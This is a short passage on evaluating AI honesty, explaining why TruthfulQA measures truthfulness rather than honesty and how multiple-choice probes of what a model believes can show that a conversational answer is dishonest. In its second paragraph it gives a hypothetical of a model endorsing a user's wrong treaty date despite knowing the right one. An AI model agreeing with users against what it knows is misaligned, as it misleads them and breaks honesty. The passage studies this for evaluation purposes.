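Honesty is harder to measure, because a false answer is dishonest only if the model has reason to think it is false. TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, so a model that repeats a misconception it learned in training is marked wrong without being dishonest. An open-ended answer that avoids the question contains nothing false, but it may withhold something the model knows.

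A test of honesty needs evidence of both what the model accepts as true and what it tells the user. Multiple-choice questions can help show what the model accepts as true if the evaluator rules out guessing and clues in the options. For example, if a model reliably picks the right date for a treaty but endorses a user's wrong date in conversation, it probably knows the right date. The conversational answer is evidence of sycophancy, and the multiple-choice result makes it reasonable to call that answer dishonest rather than mistaken.
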